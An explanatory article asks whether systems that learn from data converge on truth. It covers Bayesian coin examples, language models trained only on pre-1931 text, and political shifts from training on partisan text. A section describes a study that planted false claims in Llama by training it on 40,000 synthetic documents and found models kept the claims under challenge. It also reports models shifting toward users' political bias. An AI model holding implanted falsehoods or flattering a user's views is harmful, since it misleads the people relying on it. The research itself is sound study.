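# Do systems that learn from data converge on the truth or on opinions shaped by their history?

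## What does it mean for a learning system to converge on the truth?

A learning system, or learner, is any procedure that turns data into predictions or beliefs, such as a formula for estimating an average, a spam filter or the neural network behind a chatbot. Statisticians, philosophers of science and computer scientists use the word "convergence" for two different outcomes as data accumulate. A learner's conclusions may approach the truth, or the conclusions of several learners may approach one another. Two copies of the same system can reach different answers if they receive different data, or the same data in a different order. More evidence sometimes removes the difference and sometimes never does, although one might expect enough evidence to override whatever a learner started from.

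### Hypotheses and inductive bias

Every learner has a hypothesis space, the set of answers it can represent. If a program fits straight lines to points on a graph, its hypothesis space is the set of straight lines, and it cannot produce a curve no matter how much data it gets. If the true relation is a curve, the truth lies outside the hypothesis space, which statisticians call misspecification.

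A larger hypothesis space avoids that problem but creates another, because many hypotheses can fit the same data equally well. If ten points lie on a line, the line fits them, but so do infinitely many curves that pass through all ten points and differ in between. Which one the learner chooses depends on its inductive bias, which is anything that makes it prefer one hypothesis to another that fits the data equally well.

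The bias can be hard, as when a program simply has no curves to offer, or soft. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, illustrates the soft kind with a long polynomial, a formula with terms in x, x², x³ and so on. The program looks for the coefficients w that make this sum smallest:

misfit to the data + Σ γʲ wⱼ², with γ greater than 1

The second part is a penalty that grows steeply with the power j. When the points fall on a line, the line is the best choice because it fits them with the smallest penalty, but higher powers remain available if they are needed to fit the data. In Wilson's trials, a polynomial of order 15 with this penalty did at least as well as unpenalized polynomials of order 2 and order 15, on simple and complicated curves and with few or many data points.

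"Bias" is a neutral term here. A training sample is always finite, and *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) concludes that a learner could not generalize beyond its sample without inductive bias. Whether a particular bias helps or hurts depends on what the truth is. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) illustrates this with a hypothesis so rigid that good evidence does not change it.

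Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, a study of one proposed universal method of prediction, argues that no design, however clever, can avoid such dependence on luck, and retells an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any computer program that reads a string of 0s and 1s and outputs a probability for the next digit, we can build a string that the program will never learn to predict. At each step, we run the program and write down a digit to which it gives a probability of one half or less. The program never learns the string, even though the string follows an exact rule that a computer can carry out. So every claim that a learner converges on the truth holds only under certain conditions.

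### Bayes' rule

Some learners have their inductive bias written down as numbers. A Bayesian learner starts with a probability for each hypothesis, its prior, and after the data arrive it has a new probability for each, its posterior. The rule that leads from one to the other carries the name of Thomas Bayes, to whose paper of 1763 the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* traces some of the core ideas of the approach. In words: take the probability that the hypothesis had before, multiply it by the probability that the hypothesis gave to the evidence, and divide by the overall probability of the evidence. In symbols, with H for the hypothesis and E for the evidence:

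P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Suppose a coin is either fair or weighted so that it lands heads 80% of the time, and the learner gives each possibility a prior of 0.5. If the coin lands heads, the posterior for the weighted coin is 0.8 × 0.5 divided by (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5), or about 0.62. A second head raises it to about 0.72. Because the rule only multiplies, heads followed by tails leads to the same posterior as tails followed by heads. A hypothesis with a prior of zero stays at zero whatever happens. *The Problem of the Priors, or Posteriors?* (Lin, 2025) discusses this worry as a common reason for giving every live possibility some probability.

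### Two learners and a coin

Take two identical learners, A and B, and a coin whose chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 1. Both start with a uniform prior, which treats all these values alike. For this prior, Bayes' rule has a simple result: after h heads in n tosses, the learner's estimate of the chance of heads (the average of its posterior) is

(h + 1) / (n + 2)

The prior has the same effect as two imaginary tosses, one heads and one tails. Neither A nor B makes a mistake, but A gets 8 heads in 10 tosses and estimates 9/12 = 0.75, while B gets 3 heads in 10 and estimates 4/12 = 0.33.

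Suppose now that both batches came from one coin with a true 0.6 chance of heads. This is quite possible, since such a coin gives exactly 8 heads in about one in eight batches of ten tosses, and exactly 3 heads in about one in 24. Both learners then watch the same 1,000 further tosses, of which 600 are heads. A's estimate becomes 609/1,012 = 0.602 and B's becomes 604/1,012 = 0.597. The gap between them falls from 5/12 to 5/1,012, and it keeps shrinking as they see more tosses. If each learner makes its own 1,000 tosses instead, chance adds a typical difference of about 0.02 between their estimates, which also shrinks with more tosses, but more slowly.

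If the learners had different coins, say with true chances of heads of 0.8 and 0.3, the same procedure would make both estimates more accurate but move them further apart as data accumulated. With 800 heads in A's next 1,000 tosses and 300 in B's, the estimates are 0.799 and 0.300, and the gap between them has grown from 0.42 after ten tosses to 0.50.

A learner is usually said to converge to the truth when its probability for the true hypothesis approaches 1 as data accumulate. This definition needs a small change for the single coin because, as Lin notes, a uniform prior gives an interval a probability equal to its length, and so gives any single value, including 0.6, a probability of zero. For the coin, convergence instead means that the probability of any interval around 0.6, however narrow, approaches 1. The spread of A's posterior (its standard deviation) fell from 0.12 after the ten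 tosses to about 0.015 after the thousand more.

The definition sets no limit on how long convergence may take. Lin's survey chapter *Convergence to the Truth* uses the question of whether all ravens are black to distinguish several standards. An observer answers "yes" until a raven of another colour turns up. If any such raven would eventually turn up, this observer ends with the right answer in every possible case. But no number of ravens fixed in advance is enough to guarantee the right answer, since the next one may be the exception. For a coin, or an urn of black and white balls, even eventual success in every possible case is unachievable. The achievable standard is that with enough draws the estimate is very probably close to the truth. Mathematicians have proved results of this kind for Bayesian learners, provided that the process behind the data is among the learner's hypotheses,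 but these results don't guarantee that a learner's current answer is right.

### Agreement is not truth

If A and B watch the same coin, whose true share of heads is 0.6, they end up agreeing, and both are right. If both instead watch through a camera that misreads a quarter of all tails as heads, the recorded share of heads is 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.7. Both then converge on 0.7 with growing confidence, so they agree but are wrong. If only A uses the camera, A settles at 0.7 and B at 0.6, and A is wrong. If they watch two coins with different biases, their estimates differ and both are right, because each estimate describes a different coin.

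Statisticians call it merging of opinions when two learners' probabilities grow ever closer as they receive the same data, whether or not the learners are right. If learners all converge on the truth about a question, their opinions on it must merge. The camera example shows why merging does not imply convergence on the truth.

In *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878), the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce gave a classic statement of the hope that the two coincide in the end. He described several people measuring the speed of light, one from the transits of Venus, another from the eclipses of Jupiter's moons, and others by the laboratory methods of Fizeau and Foucault. Their results differ at first but converge as each person improves their method. Peirce thought all of science worked this way, and he explained truth as "the opinion which is fated to be ultimately agreed to by all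 who investigate". In another text he added that the final conclusion "depends entirely upon the observations", whatever opinion the investigator had at the start.

Peirce conceded that human perversity might cause an arbitrary proposition to be universally accepted for as long as the human race lasts. He held that the proposition would still not be true, because investigation carried far enough would overturn it, even if another species had to carry it out. Scholars dispute whether he meant to define truth at all. Lin points out that if truth were just whatever inquiry ends up with, it would be trivial to praise a method for leading there. He sides with those who read Peirce as a realist, for whom the facts do not depend on inquiry.

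On either reading, we can test the claim that enough investigation removes the effect of the starting point. Peirce's examples also assume that investigators change their instruments and compare methods. Sooner or later one of his astronomers would have checked the camera, whereas A and B only count what it delivers.

### How neural networks and language models learn

Most of the learners in current use are neural networks, and they arrive at their answers by a different route from the coin learners. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic whose result depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, the weights. Training begins with random weights. A program then takes a small batch of examples, measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones, works out for each weight which way a small change would reduce the error, and moves the weight slightly in that direction.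 In symbols,

new w = old w − η × ∂L/∂w

where L is the error on the batch, ∂L/∂w is the slope of that error as the weight w changes, and η is a small step size. Then comes the next batch, and so on for thousands or millions of rounds.

This procedure has an inductive bias even though nobody writes down a prior. *The Relativity of Induction* (2020) locates the bias in the network's architecture, its initial weights, the rule for correcting them, when training stops and how errors are scored, and describes tuning all of these to one's actual beliefs as a complex craft.

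A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers first collect a huge number of examples from across the internet, filter out harmful and duplicate material, and try to balance topics and sources. In pretraining, the network goes through this text with the loop just described. The target is always the piece of text that actually came next, whether or not it is true. The developers then tune the model to respond to questions instead of merely continuing a document, for instance by using sample answers that people have written or people's ratings of the model's own answers. In *AI Safety Report 2026*, heise online reports that improvements in capability increasingly come from this later stage. Two models with the same pretraining can therefore still differ after tuning.

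### Four sources of divergence

Learners can reach different conclusions because their data, training runs, or assumptions differ, or because what they conclude affects the data they get next. Distinguishing these causes is useful because fixing one does not fix another.

A and B disagree after ten tosses each of the same coin because they saw different tosses. If they pool their data, both have 20 tosses, 11 of them heads, and both estimate the probability of heads as 12/22, or about 0.55.

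Sharing data does not help when learners already have the same data and differ only in their training runs. The coin learners don't have this problem, because their formula has no random element and ignores the order of the tosses. A neural network's result can depend on both its random initial weights and the order of its training batches. Two runs may end with different weights that fit the training examples equally well but give different answers on other inputs.

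Learners that have the same data and no random element can still differ because they start with different assumptions. A third learner, C, starts with a strong prior that coins are fair, as if it had already counted 50 heads and 50 tails. After the batch with 8 heads in 10, C's estimate rises only to 58/110, or 0.53, while A's rose to 0.75. A further 1,000 tosses with 600 heads bring C to 0.593 and A to 0.602, so the difference is shrinking. It would never go away if C had given a prior of zero to everything except a fair coin.

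To see the last source, suppose A and B have the same coin again, with a true chance of heads of 0.6, but each toss is now a bet that wins a dollar on heads and loses a dollar on tails. A learner bets only while its estimate is above 0.5, and it sees the result of a toss only if it bet on it. A's estimate is 0.75, so it keeps betting, and over a long series its estimate will very probably settle near 0.6. B's estimate is 0.33, so it stops betting and sees no more results. Its arithmetic was correct, but its estimate stays at 0.33, and it passes up a bet that would have earned 20 cents a toss on average. This is path dependence, in which an accident early in the learner's history fixes its conclusion and no later data remove the effect.

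## Do identical systems trained on different data reach different conclusions?

Identical systems trained on different data reach different conclusions on some questions but not on others. The coin learners A and B disagreed because they had seen different tosses. Researchers can set up much the same situation with language models by training two identical copies of a network on different text and asking both the same questions. Any difference in their answers then comes from the text, apart from the chance variation between two runs on the same text. Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so most experiments start with a model that is already trained and train copies of it further.

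### Models that have only read old text

The closest thing to a full experiment is talkie, a language model with 13 billion weights whose training text stops at the end of 1930. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (*Introducing talkie*, 2026) trained it on 260 billion tokens (word fragments) of English books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and case law. They also trained a "modern twin" on FineWeb, a collection of web pages, using the same architecture and the same amount of computation.

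The two models did about equally well on tests of basic language understanding and numeracy. The 1930 model did worse on tests of knowledge, but some of those questions are about things nobody could have known in 1930. Removing those questions roughly halved the gap.

The twins differ in the quality of their text as well as in its age and subject matter, and this may explain some of the remaining gap. Old text comes from scanned pages, and the software that reads the scans makes many mistakes. In a separate test, Levine and colleagues found that, for the same amount of computation, a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions reached only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%.

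The team also tested both kinds of model on Python, a programming language created decades after 1930. Each model saw a few example programs and had 100 attempts at each problem. The old-text models solved far fewer problems than web-trained models of the same architecture, though the share they solved rises slowly with model size. Their correct solutions were all single lines or small changes to an example. For example, given a function that shifts every letter five places along the alphabet, talkie changed a plus to a minus to write the function that reverses the shift.

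To see how a model handles events after its cutoff, researchers measure how improbable it finds a description of them:

surprise = −log₂ P(description) / length of the description in bytes

Levine and colleagues measured the probability that Talkie gave to nearly 5,000 event descriptions from the New York Times. The probability falls for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levels off.

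Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, repeated the test with 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines and several models, including their own TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion weights. The version of talkie without conversational tuning averages 1.14 bits of surprise per byte for events up to 1930 and 1.61 for later ones. Over a 100-character description, that difference makes the text about a hundred trillion times less probable. Llama 3.1, a modern model used as the baseline, shows no such rise across the decades.

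The same team then asked the models directly about events. It kept 1,744 questions that a modern Google model had answered correctly, and used that model to grade the other models' answers. The table shows the share of answers that contained some correct information not already in the question. The last column comes from a separate multiple-choice test of easy school science, where guessing would score about 25%.

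| Model | Text ends | Weights (billions) | Earlier events recalled | Later events recalled | Easy science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.2 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 30.3% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 | 13.5% | 0.2% | 36.7% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 | 20.3% | 0.6% | 43.3% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 | 53.3% | 0.9% | 55.8% |

These models differ in size as well as in data, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of data as well as comparing the twins does. But it does show that a model with no intended access to anything after 1930 can do reasonably well at school science. Talkie beats GPT-2 XL, a web-trained model from 2019 that has about an eighth as many weights and scored 50.8%. The more recent Qwen3-4B scored 77.4% with fewer than a third of talkie's weights.

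Researchers have measured much less of what these models produce on social questions. Levine and colleagues warn that talkie reflects the values of its texts and can offend. In Boing Boing's *Talkie is an AI language model trained only on pre-1931 texts*, one writer gave a personal impression of the model, comparing it to an educated gentleman of the high imperial era, "amazingly well-read, and yet full of bad ideas".

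Luo and colleagues studied a less contentious matter, the meanings of words that changed during industrialization. Their model, TypewriterLM, defined a coach as a covered vehicle drawn by two horses, and its definition of matches did not mention the kind that light a fire. Yet it defined a train as a body of cars behind a locomotive. They describe the result as "one possible 1913 worldview". Nearly 98% of their 54 billion tokens come from books in Harvard Library's collections, mostly American ones, and a model trained on a different library from the same year could have learned a different worldview.

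### Leaks from the future

All these comparisons depend on keeping later text out of the training data, which nobody has fully managed. An earlier version of talkie with 7 billion weights could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list New Deal laws. The version with 13 billion weights contains some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks to likely sources. The model gave 1918 as the year of Czechoslovakia's founding, and an earlier version could describe the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. In both cases the cause seems to be a library catalogue that dates a series by its first volume. A volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States* that mentions the new republic passed the filter because the series began in 1882. The journal of the House of Representatives passed because it began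 in 1789.

The low figures for later events in the table are weaker evidence against leakage than they seem. TypewriterLM recalled only a fifth of the events it should have been able to recall, so it would probably fail to recall most leaked events too. Luo and colleagues add that later social values may also have leaked in, and that these are harder to detect than a date.

Modern influence can also enter after pretraining. The talkie team used one of Anthropic's Claude models to grade talkie's answers during tuning, and after this tuning the 7-billion-parameter version wrote in numbered lists like those in modern web articles. Luo and colleagues avoided some of this influence by allowing only answers made up of words from a pre-1913 passage and a few function words such as "the".

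Asking a modern model to write as if it lived in the past takes much less compute than training a new one, but *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found no evidence that this approach produces convincing results. The paper describes training from scratch on old books as the only method guaranteed to avoid anachronism, though this depends on the books being dated correctly. Fittschen, Li and colleagues (2025) also found that models trained from scratch on historical text were better at keeping periods separate.

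Other projects could provide cleaner comparisons. Researchers at the University of Zurich have built Ranke-4B, which daily.dev describes as a family of models with 4 billion weights each and cutoffs in 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 and 1946. Asking all five the same question would show how the answer changes as the training text gets more recent. DatedGPT takes a similar approach with smaller models and recent years, and *Lüshi-1840* (2026) extends the method to Classical Chinese with a cutoff of 1840.

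### One model, opposed texts

Old and new texts differ in many ways besides their political content. To isolate the effect of that content, researchers train copies of one finished model on texts with opposing views.

In an early example, *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023), Feng, Park and colleagues collected left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning text from both news outlets and Reddit, making six sets of about equal size. They removed what a classifier marked as possible hate speech, then further trained copies of two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on each set.

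To measure the result, the researchers used the 62 statements of the Political Compass, a popular online questionnaire. It gives a social score from −10 (liberal) to 10 (conservative) and an economic score from −10 (left) to 10 (right). RoBERTa fills in blanks, so they had it complete a sentence about whether "I" agree with each statement. They added up the probabilities it gave to words such as "agree" and "endorse" and compared the total with the total for words such as "disagree".

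Left-leaning text generally moved the models to the left and right-leaning text moved them to the right. The largest shift Feng and colleagues highlight was in RoBERTa's social score, which went from 2.97 to −3.03 after training on left-leaning Reddit posts. This 6-point shift was unusual. On average, RoBERTa's social score moved by 1.60 points with Reddit text and 0.64 with news, on a 20-point scale. They suspect the shifts were usually small because there was too little additional text or training to overcome what the models had already learned.

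They then trained versions of RoBERTa to detect hate speech and misinformation. The versions trained earlier on left- and right-leaning text had similar overall accuracy, but they behaved differently depending on which group a comment targeted or which outlet a claim came from.

Newer work uses much larger models and better-matched text. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) trained copies of the same models on either the Wikipedia or the Grokipedia versions of 52,304 articles. Grokipedia is an encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI produces with its own language model. Both sets of articles cover the same topics, so the copies' training data differs mainly in how it treats those topics.

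The researchers measured whose arguments the model accepted, rather than asking for its opinions. A simulated user argued with the model for five turns about a political proposition, and a panel of other language models judged whether each reply endorsed the user's argument. In some conversations, left- and right-leaning users defended the same position for different reasons. For example, both might oppose a tax increase, the left-leaning user because it burdens workers and the right-leaning user because the state is overreaching. Before this extra training, the models accepted arguments from left-leaning users more often, even when the position was the same.

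Elbouanani and colleagues report that training on political text from a different encyclopedia could largely erase the advantage of left-leaning users, or even reverse it. This is stronger evidence than Feng's questionnaire scores because it comes from long exchanges in which the researchers controlled the position, the speaker's politics and apparent expertise. But language models played the users and did most of the judging. On a sample of 100 replies, the judging panel agreed well with human annotators about whether a reply endorsed the user.

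*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) describes earlier work that found Chinese state-coordinated media in multilingual training text. Further training on this material made models more favourable towards the Chinese government.

The usual leftward lean of language models may also come from their data. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) examined the training sets of three openly documented model families and found that left-leaning documents were 1.66 to 6.29 times as common as right-leaning ones. The experiments show that such an imbalance could produce the lean, but not how much of it comes from pretraining and how much from later tuning.

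### False claims planted in training documents

Questions of political judgement have no agreed correct answer, so a shift in a model's answers does not show that it has moved away from the truth. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment with claims they knew to be false.

They chose 24 claims of varying plausibility, in four groups. The first group concerned events after the model's training data ended, such as the claim that Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025. The second contradicted recent news that the model had probably read, such as the claim that the golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022. The third sounded technical and reasonable, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. The fourth contradicted basic knowledge,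 such as the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square.

For each claim, a language model described in detail a world in which the claim is true, then wrote 40,000 documents set in that world, including news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. The researchers mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web documents and trained a copy of Meta's 70-billion-weight Llama 3.3 on the mixture. They compared this copy with the original model, the original given a prompt asserting the claim, and another copy whose weights they had edited directly.

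A model could repeat a claim without using it for anything else, so repetition is weak evidence of belief. Slocum and colleagues therefore say a model believes a claim only if it applies the claim in related tasks, maintains it when challenged, and encodes it internally much as it encodes true statements.

One planted claim was that cakes normally bake at 450 °F (the usual figure is 350 °F). The researchers asked the model to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules in commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's oven maintenance costs. In practical tasks like these, models trained on the documents mostly relied on the false claim, except when it was among the most blatant falsehoods. The false law of gravity even altered a model's estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

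Models that had only received the claim in a prompt also used it in such tasks, but they often dropped it under pressure, while the document-trained models mostly kept it. Telling the document-trained models that they had just been trained on something false, and should answer from common sense and first principles, lowered their rate of false answers only slightly. When a second model pointed out contradictions in a four-turn debate, they often argued back with details from the invented world.

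*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tried to make models hold claims just as firmly without training a separate model for each claim. It trained models to treat the contents of a marked section of the prompt as true. This worked better than ordinary prompting, but in longer arguments the models still abandoned these claims more easily than models abandoned claims learned from documents.

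Slocum and colleagues then planted six false claims in Qwen3-32B, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering, and extended that reasoning up to about 1,200 tokens. No method of extending it consistently reduced the false answers. In one transcript, the reasoning included the common advice of 350 °F but ended with 450 °F. The test used only one model and six claims, so it doesn't show what longer reasoning would do in stronger models.

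For the internal test, the researchers trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to separate true from false statements using the list of numbers by which the model encodes each one. An ordinary probe classed most planted claims as true. A stricter probe, trained on examples that included planted claims, classed most planted claims as false, but it missed all those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about recent news. Even where it succeeds, the probe may be detecting that the synthetic documents use more words of surprise than normal text.

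The blatant falsehoods were less stable in all these tests. A model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to find the error in a text that stated it. The correct inverse-square law appears in textbooks and worked examples, and it fits with much else the model has learned. Forty thousand documents could therefore change the model's belief about a cake's baking temperature more easily than its belief about gravity.

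One reason to be careful with the results for the most recent events is that the researchers picked surprising true events and planted the claim that they had not happened, so the false version often sounded more plausible. In many cases the original model already favoured it. The planted documents also all agreed with one another, which is rarely true of the open web. According to earlier studies that Slocum and colleagues cite, models given conflicting claims tend to favour the more frequent one, or the one whose source looks more trustworthy.

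### Comparing models on the market

The best-known evidence that language models differ politically comes from finished products. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues compared 19 models from the United States, China, Russia, Europe and the Middle East in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024), which *npj Artificial Intelligence* published in January 2026.

The researchers asked each model to describe 3,991 politically relevant people in each of the six official UN languages it supports, using neutral prompts such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden." In a new conversation, the same model read its own description and rated, on a five-point scale, what the writer seemed to think of the person. This method avoids asking for political opinions directly, because small changes in wording can change the answer. To average the ratings by cause, the researchers had labelled each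 person with the causes that person supported or opposed.

Ratings differed most between Chinese models answering in Chinese and American models answering in English. The American group gave much better ratings to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while the Chinese group gave better ratings to leaders from the Soviet Union, North Korea, Russia and China.

Models from the same country also differed. In English, Google's Gemini gave higher ratings to people associated with progressive causes, and xAI's Grok to those associated with national sovereignty. Among Chinese models answering in Chinese, Alibaba's Qwen leaned towards the United States and Europe compared with Baidu's model, which leaned towards China and Russia.

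We can't conclude that the training data caused these differences, because the models differed in other ways too. They ranged from 7 billion to about 400 billion weights and had different architectures. Their makers chose different texts, different people to rate answers during tuning, and in some cases different standing instructions. Any of these could make Gemini and Grok describe a politician differently. Buyl and colleagues say they did not try to identify causes, because most companies disclose too little about how they build their models.

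Before conversational tuning, Talkie gave the correct year and some further correct detail for only 2.9% of events up to 1930. After tuning, it did so for 34.5%, although the historical text was the same. If tuning can change answers about dated events this much, we can't isolate the effect of the underlying text by comparing finished products.

Scoring is another difficulty because each model graded its own descriptions. When comparing regions and languages, the researchers subtracted each group's overall average, which corrects for a model that inflates everyone's scores but not for one that inflates the scores of particular politicians.

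Comparing one model's answers in several languages comes closer to a controlled experiment, since the weights stay the same. Buyl and colleagues found that models were more critical of the West in Russian and more favourable to free-market advocates in Arabic. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models gave their most libertarian-left answers in English and more centrist or right-leaning ones in languages such as Turkish, Slovenian and Romanian. One possible cause is the texts available in each language, but the study also names the wording of the translations and the models' uneven command of the languages.

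A model's measured ideology also depends on who is asking. *Artificial intelligence acts as an ‘ideological chameleon’ and may deepen political polarization* (La Banca, 2026) reports that researchers at the State University of Campinas in Brazil tested 21 models and found that all of them shifted towards the user's own bias. A single score for a model's politics therefore describes its behaviour under the prompts used, and different prompts could reverse the ranking of two models.

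### What moved with the data

Talkie and its twin differ less in numeracy and basic language understanding than in anything else researchers have compared. This is probably because books from 1930 and web pages from the 2020s contain the same arithmetic. On arithmetic, the two models are like learners who watched different tosses of the same coin.

Everyday common sense may belong with arithmetic. Luo and colleagues tested how well models pick the most plausible continuation of a scene. After they removed scenes that require modern knowledge, talkie scored 51.2% and Qwen3-4B scored 66.2%. They then had a language model rewrite 2,048 of the remaining questions in old-fashioned prose, so that "baking cookies" might become "baking biscuits at the hearth". On these, talkie scored 52.3% and Qwen3-4B fell to 54.0%. Most of the gap came from the wording, and very little from what the models had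 learned about everyday life.

Models' factual knowledge changed when a corpus lacked a fact or when new documents contradicted a fact that had little support. Facts with strong support in other documents, such as the law of gravity, were harder to change. Political judgements changed in every experiment that used opposing texts. The changes ranged from a fraction of a point on the Political Compass to a reversal in which side's arguments a model accepted.

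The evidence for the contrast between arithmetic and politics comes from separate experiments. Levine and colleagues reported numeracy scores for their twins but no political scores, while the studies of partisan text measured politics but not arithmetic. A direct test would ask the same pair of models both kinds of question. Even then, if 1930s books and modern web pages repeat the same false story, the twins could agree and both be wrong, like the coin learners with the faulty camera.

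## Do identical systems trained on the same data agree?

Two networks trained on the same data usually get about the same test score and agree on most of the test questions. But they can give opposite answers to individual questions, and they often disagree much more on questions unlike those in the training data. Developers normally take the test questions from the same source as the training data, so equal scores are weak evidence that two networks will agree on questions from other sources.

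### How two runs come apart

A small spam filter might give every word a weight and block a message if the weights of its words add up to more than zero. When it gets a training message wrong, it adds 1 to the weight of each word in that message if it was spam, and subtracts 1 if it was genuine. All weights start at zero, and the training data are two spam messages, "click prize" and "click invoice".

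If "click prize" comes first, the filter misses it and raises "click" and "prize" to 1. The second message then scores 1, so the filter blocks it and changes nothing, which leaves "invoice" at 0. In the opposite order, "click" and "invoice" end at 1 and "prize" stays at 0. Both filters block both messages, so further passes over the same data won't change either filter. Yet a message with only the word "invoice" gets through the first filter and not the second.

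The starting weights, which are random in neural networks, can have the same effect. Suppose a third filter starts with a weight of 0.5 for "click" and 0 for the other words. It blocks both messages from the beginning, and its weights for "prize" and "invoice" stay at 0. If every spam message in the test contains "click", and no genuine message contains any of the three words, all three filters score 100%.

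Hardware noise comes from rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and adds 100 + 0.4 + 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 twice and gets 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds up to 101. Real computers keep more digits, but the processors that train neural networks split long sums among many units and can add the partial results in different orders. Each correction to a network depends on its current weights, so a difference in the last digit can grow over thousands of corrections.

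Developers can repeat the random start and the data order by reusing the seed, the number from which a program generates its random values. To remove hardware noise as well, they need software that fixes the order of additions, which often slows training. Ideal Bayesian learners, such as the coin learners, have none of these sources of variation.

### The set of equally good models

The statistician Leo Breiman pointed out in 2001 that several models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. He was concerned that if each model explains the data differently, we can't tell from their fit which explanation is right.

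Equally good models may also make opposite predictions about the same person. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, call this predictive multiplicity and propose two ways to measure it. They start from the model that a developer would normally choose, h₀, and consider every model h of the same type that makes at most slightly more errors:

error(h) ≤ error(h₀) + ε

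Here ε is a small tolerance, such as one percentage point. Ambiguity is the share of cases on which at least one model in this set contradicts h₀. Discrepancy is the largest share of cases on which any single model in the set contradicts h₀.

Suppose a bank has three models that predict whether an applicant will repay a loan. It uses model X, and the only alternatives are Y and Z. Each model is wrong about two of these ten past applicants:

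| Applicant | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repaid? | yes | no | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| Model X | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| Model Y | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| Model Z | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | no |

Y differs from X on applicants 1 and 3, and Z differs from X on applicants 1, 2, 4 and 5. Five of the ten applicants would get a different answer from at least one alternative, so the ambiguity is 50%. The discrepancy is 40%, because the switch that changes the most answers, from X to Z, changes four of the ten.

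When there are only two possible answers, two models can disagree about a case only if one of them is wrong about it. Their disagreements therefore can't outnumber their combined errors, which gives the limit that Marx and colleagues prove:

discrepancy ≤ 2 × error(h₀) + ε

Model Z reaches this limit because X has an error rate of 20%. If the chosen model is wrong in only 1% of cases and the tolerance is one percentage point, no alternative can change more than 3% of the answers.

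Ambiguity can be much higher than discrepancy because different alternatives can change the answers for different people. In one of the paper's examples, an outcome occurs when exactly one of two features is present. A linear classifier, which adds up weighted features and compares the sum with a threshold, can't represent this rule. Four such classifiers tie for the fewest errors, with 25 each on 100 cases, yet no case gets the same answer from all four. More cases of the same kind wouldn't help, because the disagreement comes from misspecification, the mismatch between the type of model and the rule.

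Marx and colleagues measured both quantities on records from the US criminal justice system. One dataset, published by the news organization ProPublica, covered 5,380 cases. The best linear model was wrong about rearrest in roughly a third of them. A single model at most one percentage point less accurate could change 17% of the predictions, and 44% of people would get the opposite prediction from at least one such model. This second share, the ambiguity, ranged from 4% to 53% across eight datasets.

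For each person, the researchers searched for the most accurate linear model whose prediction for that person differed from the chosen model's. Ordinary training might never produce most of these models, so retraining would not necessarily reverse 44% of the predictions. When they compared 1,100 models that a standard method produced under different settings, the ambiguity was only 10% and the discrepancy 7%.

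In *Why are there many equally good models?*, Parikh (2026) groups the causes into statistical, structural and procedural. Small samples and noise are statistical causes, and unrecorded variables are a structural cause. A bank can reduce the effect of a small sample by collecting more records, but that won't help if repayment depends on something its records never include, such as an applicant's health.

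### Same score, different rules

The best-known demonstration with neural networks used BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All copies started with the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the random starting weights of an added layer that outputs the answer.

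On new examples like those in the training data, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, any two copies gave the same answer to 93.1% of the questions. The researchers then tested the copies on HANS, which is designed to catch models that rely on shortcuts instead of grammar. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", although the two sentences contain the same words. On sentence pairs like this, with subject and object swapped, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% and averaged 19%.

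The copies agreed on some parts of HANS. Like the coin learners with the faulty camera, they agreed on wrong answers to questions about passive sentences, such as whether "The senators were helped by the managers" implies that the senators helped the managers. No copy scored above 4% on these questions.

McCoy and colleagues suspect that training has many equally good stopping points, and that the random start and data order determine which one a run reaches. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work by Juneja and colleagues that supports this. In a landscape where each position is a setting of the weights and the height is the training error, the copies that used grammar and those that relied on shared words lay in separate valleys.

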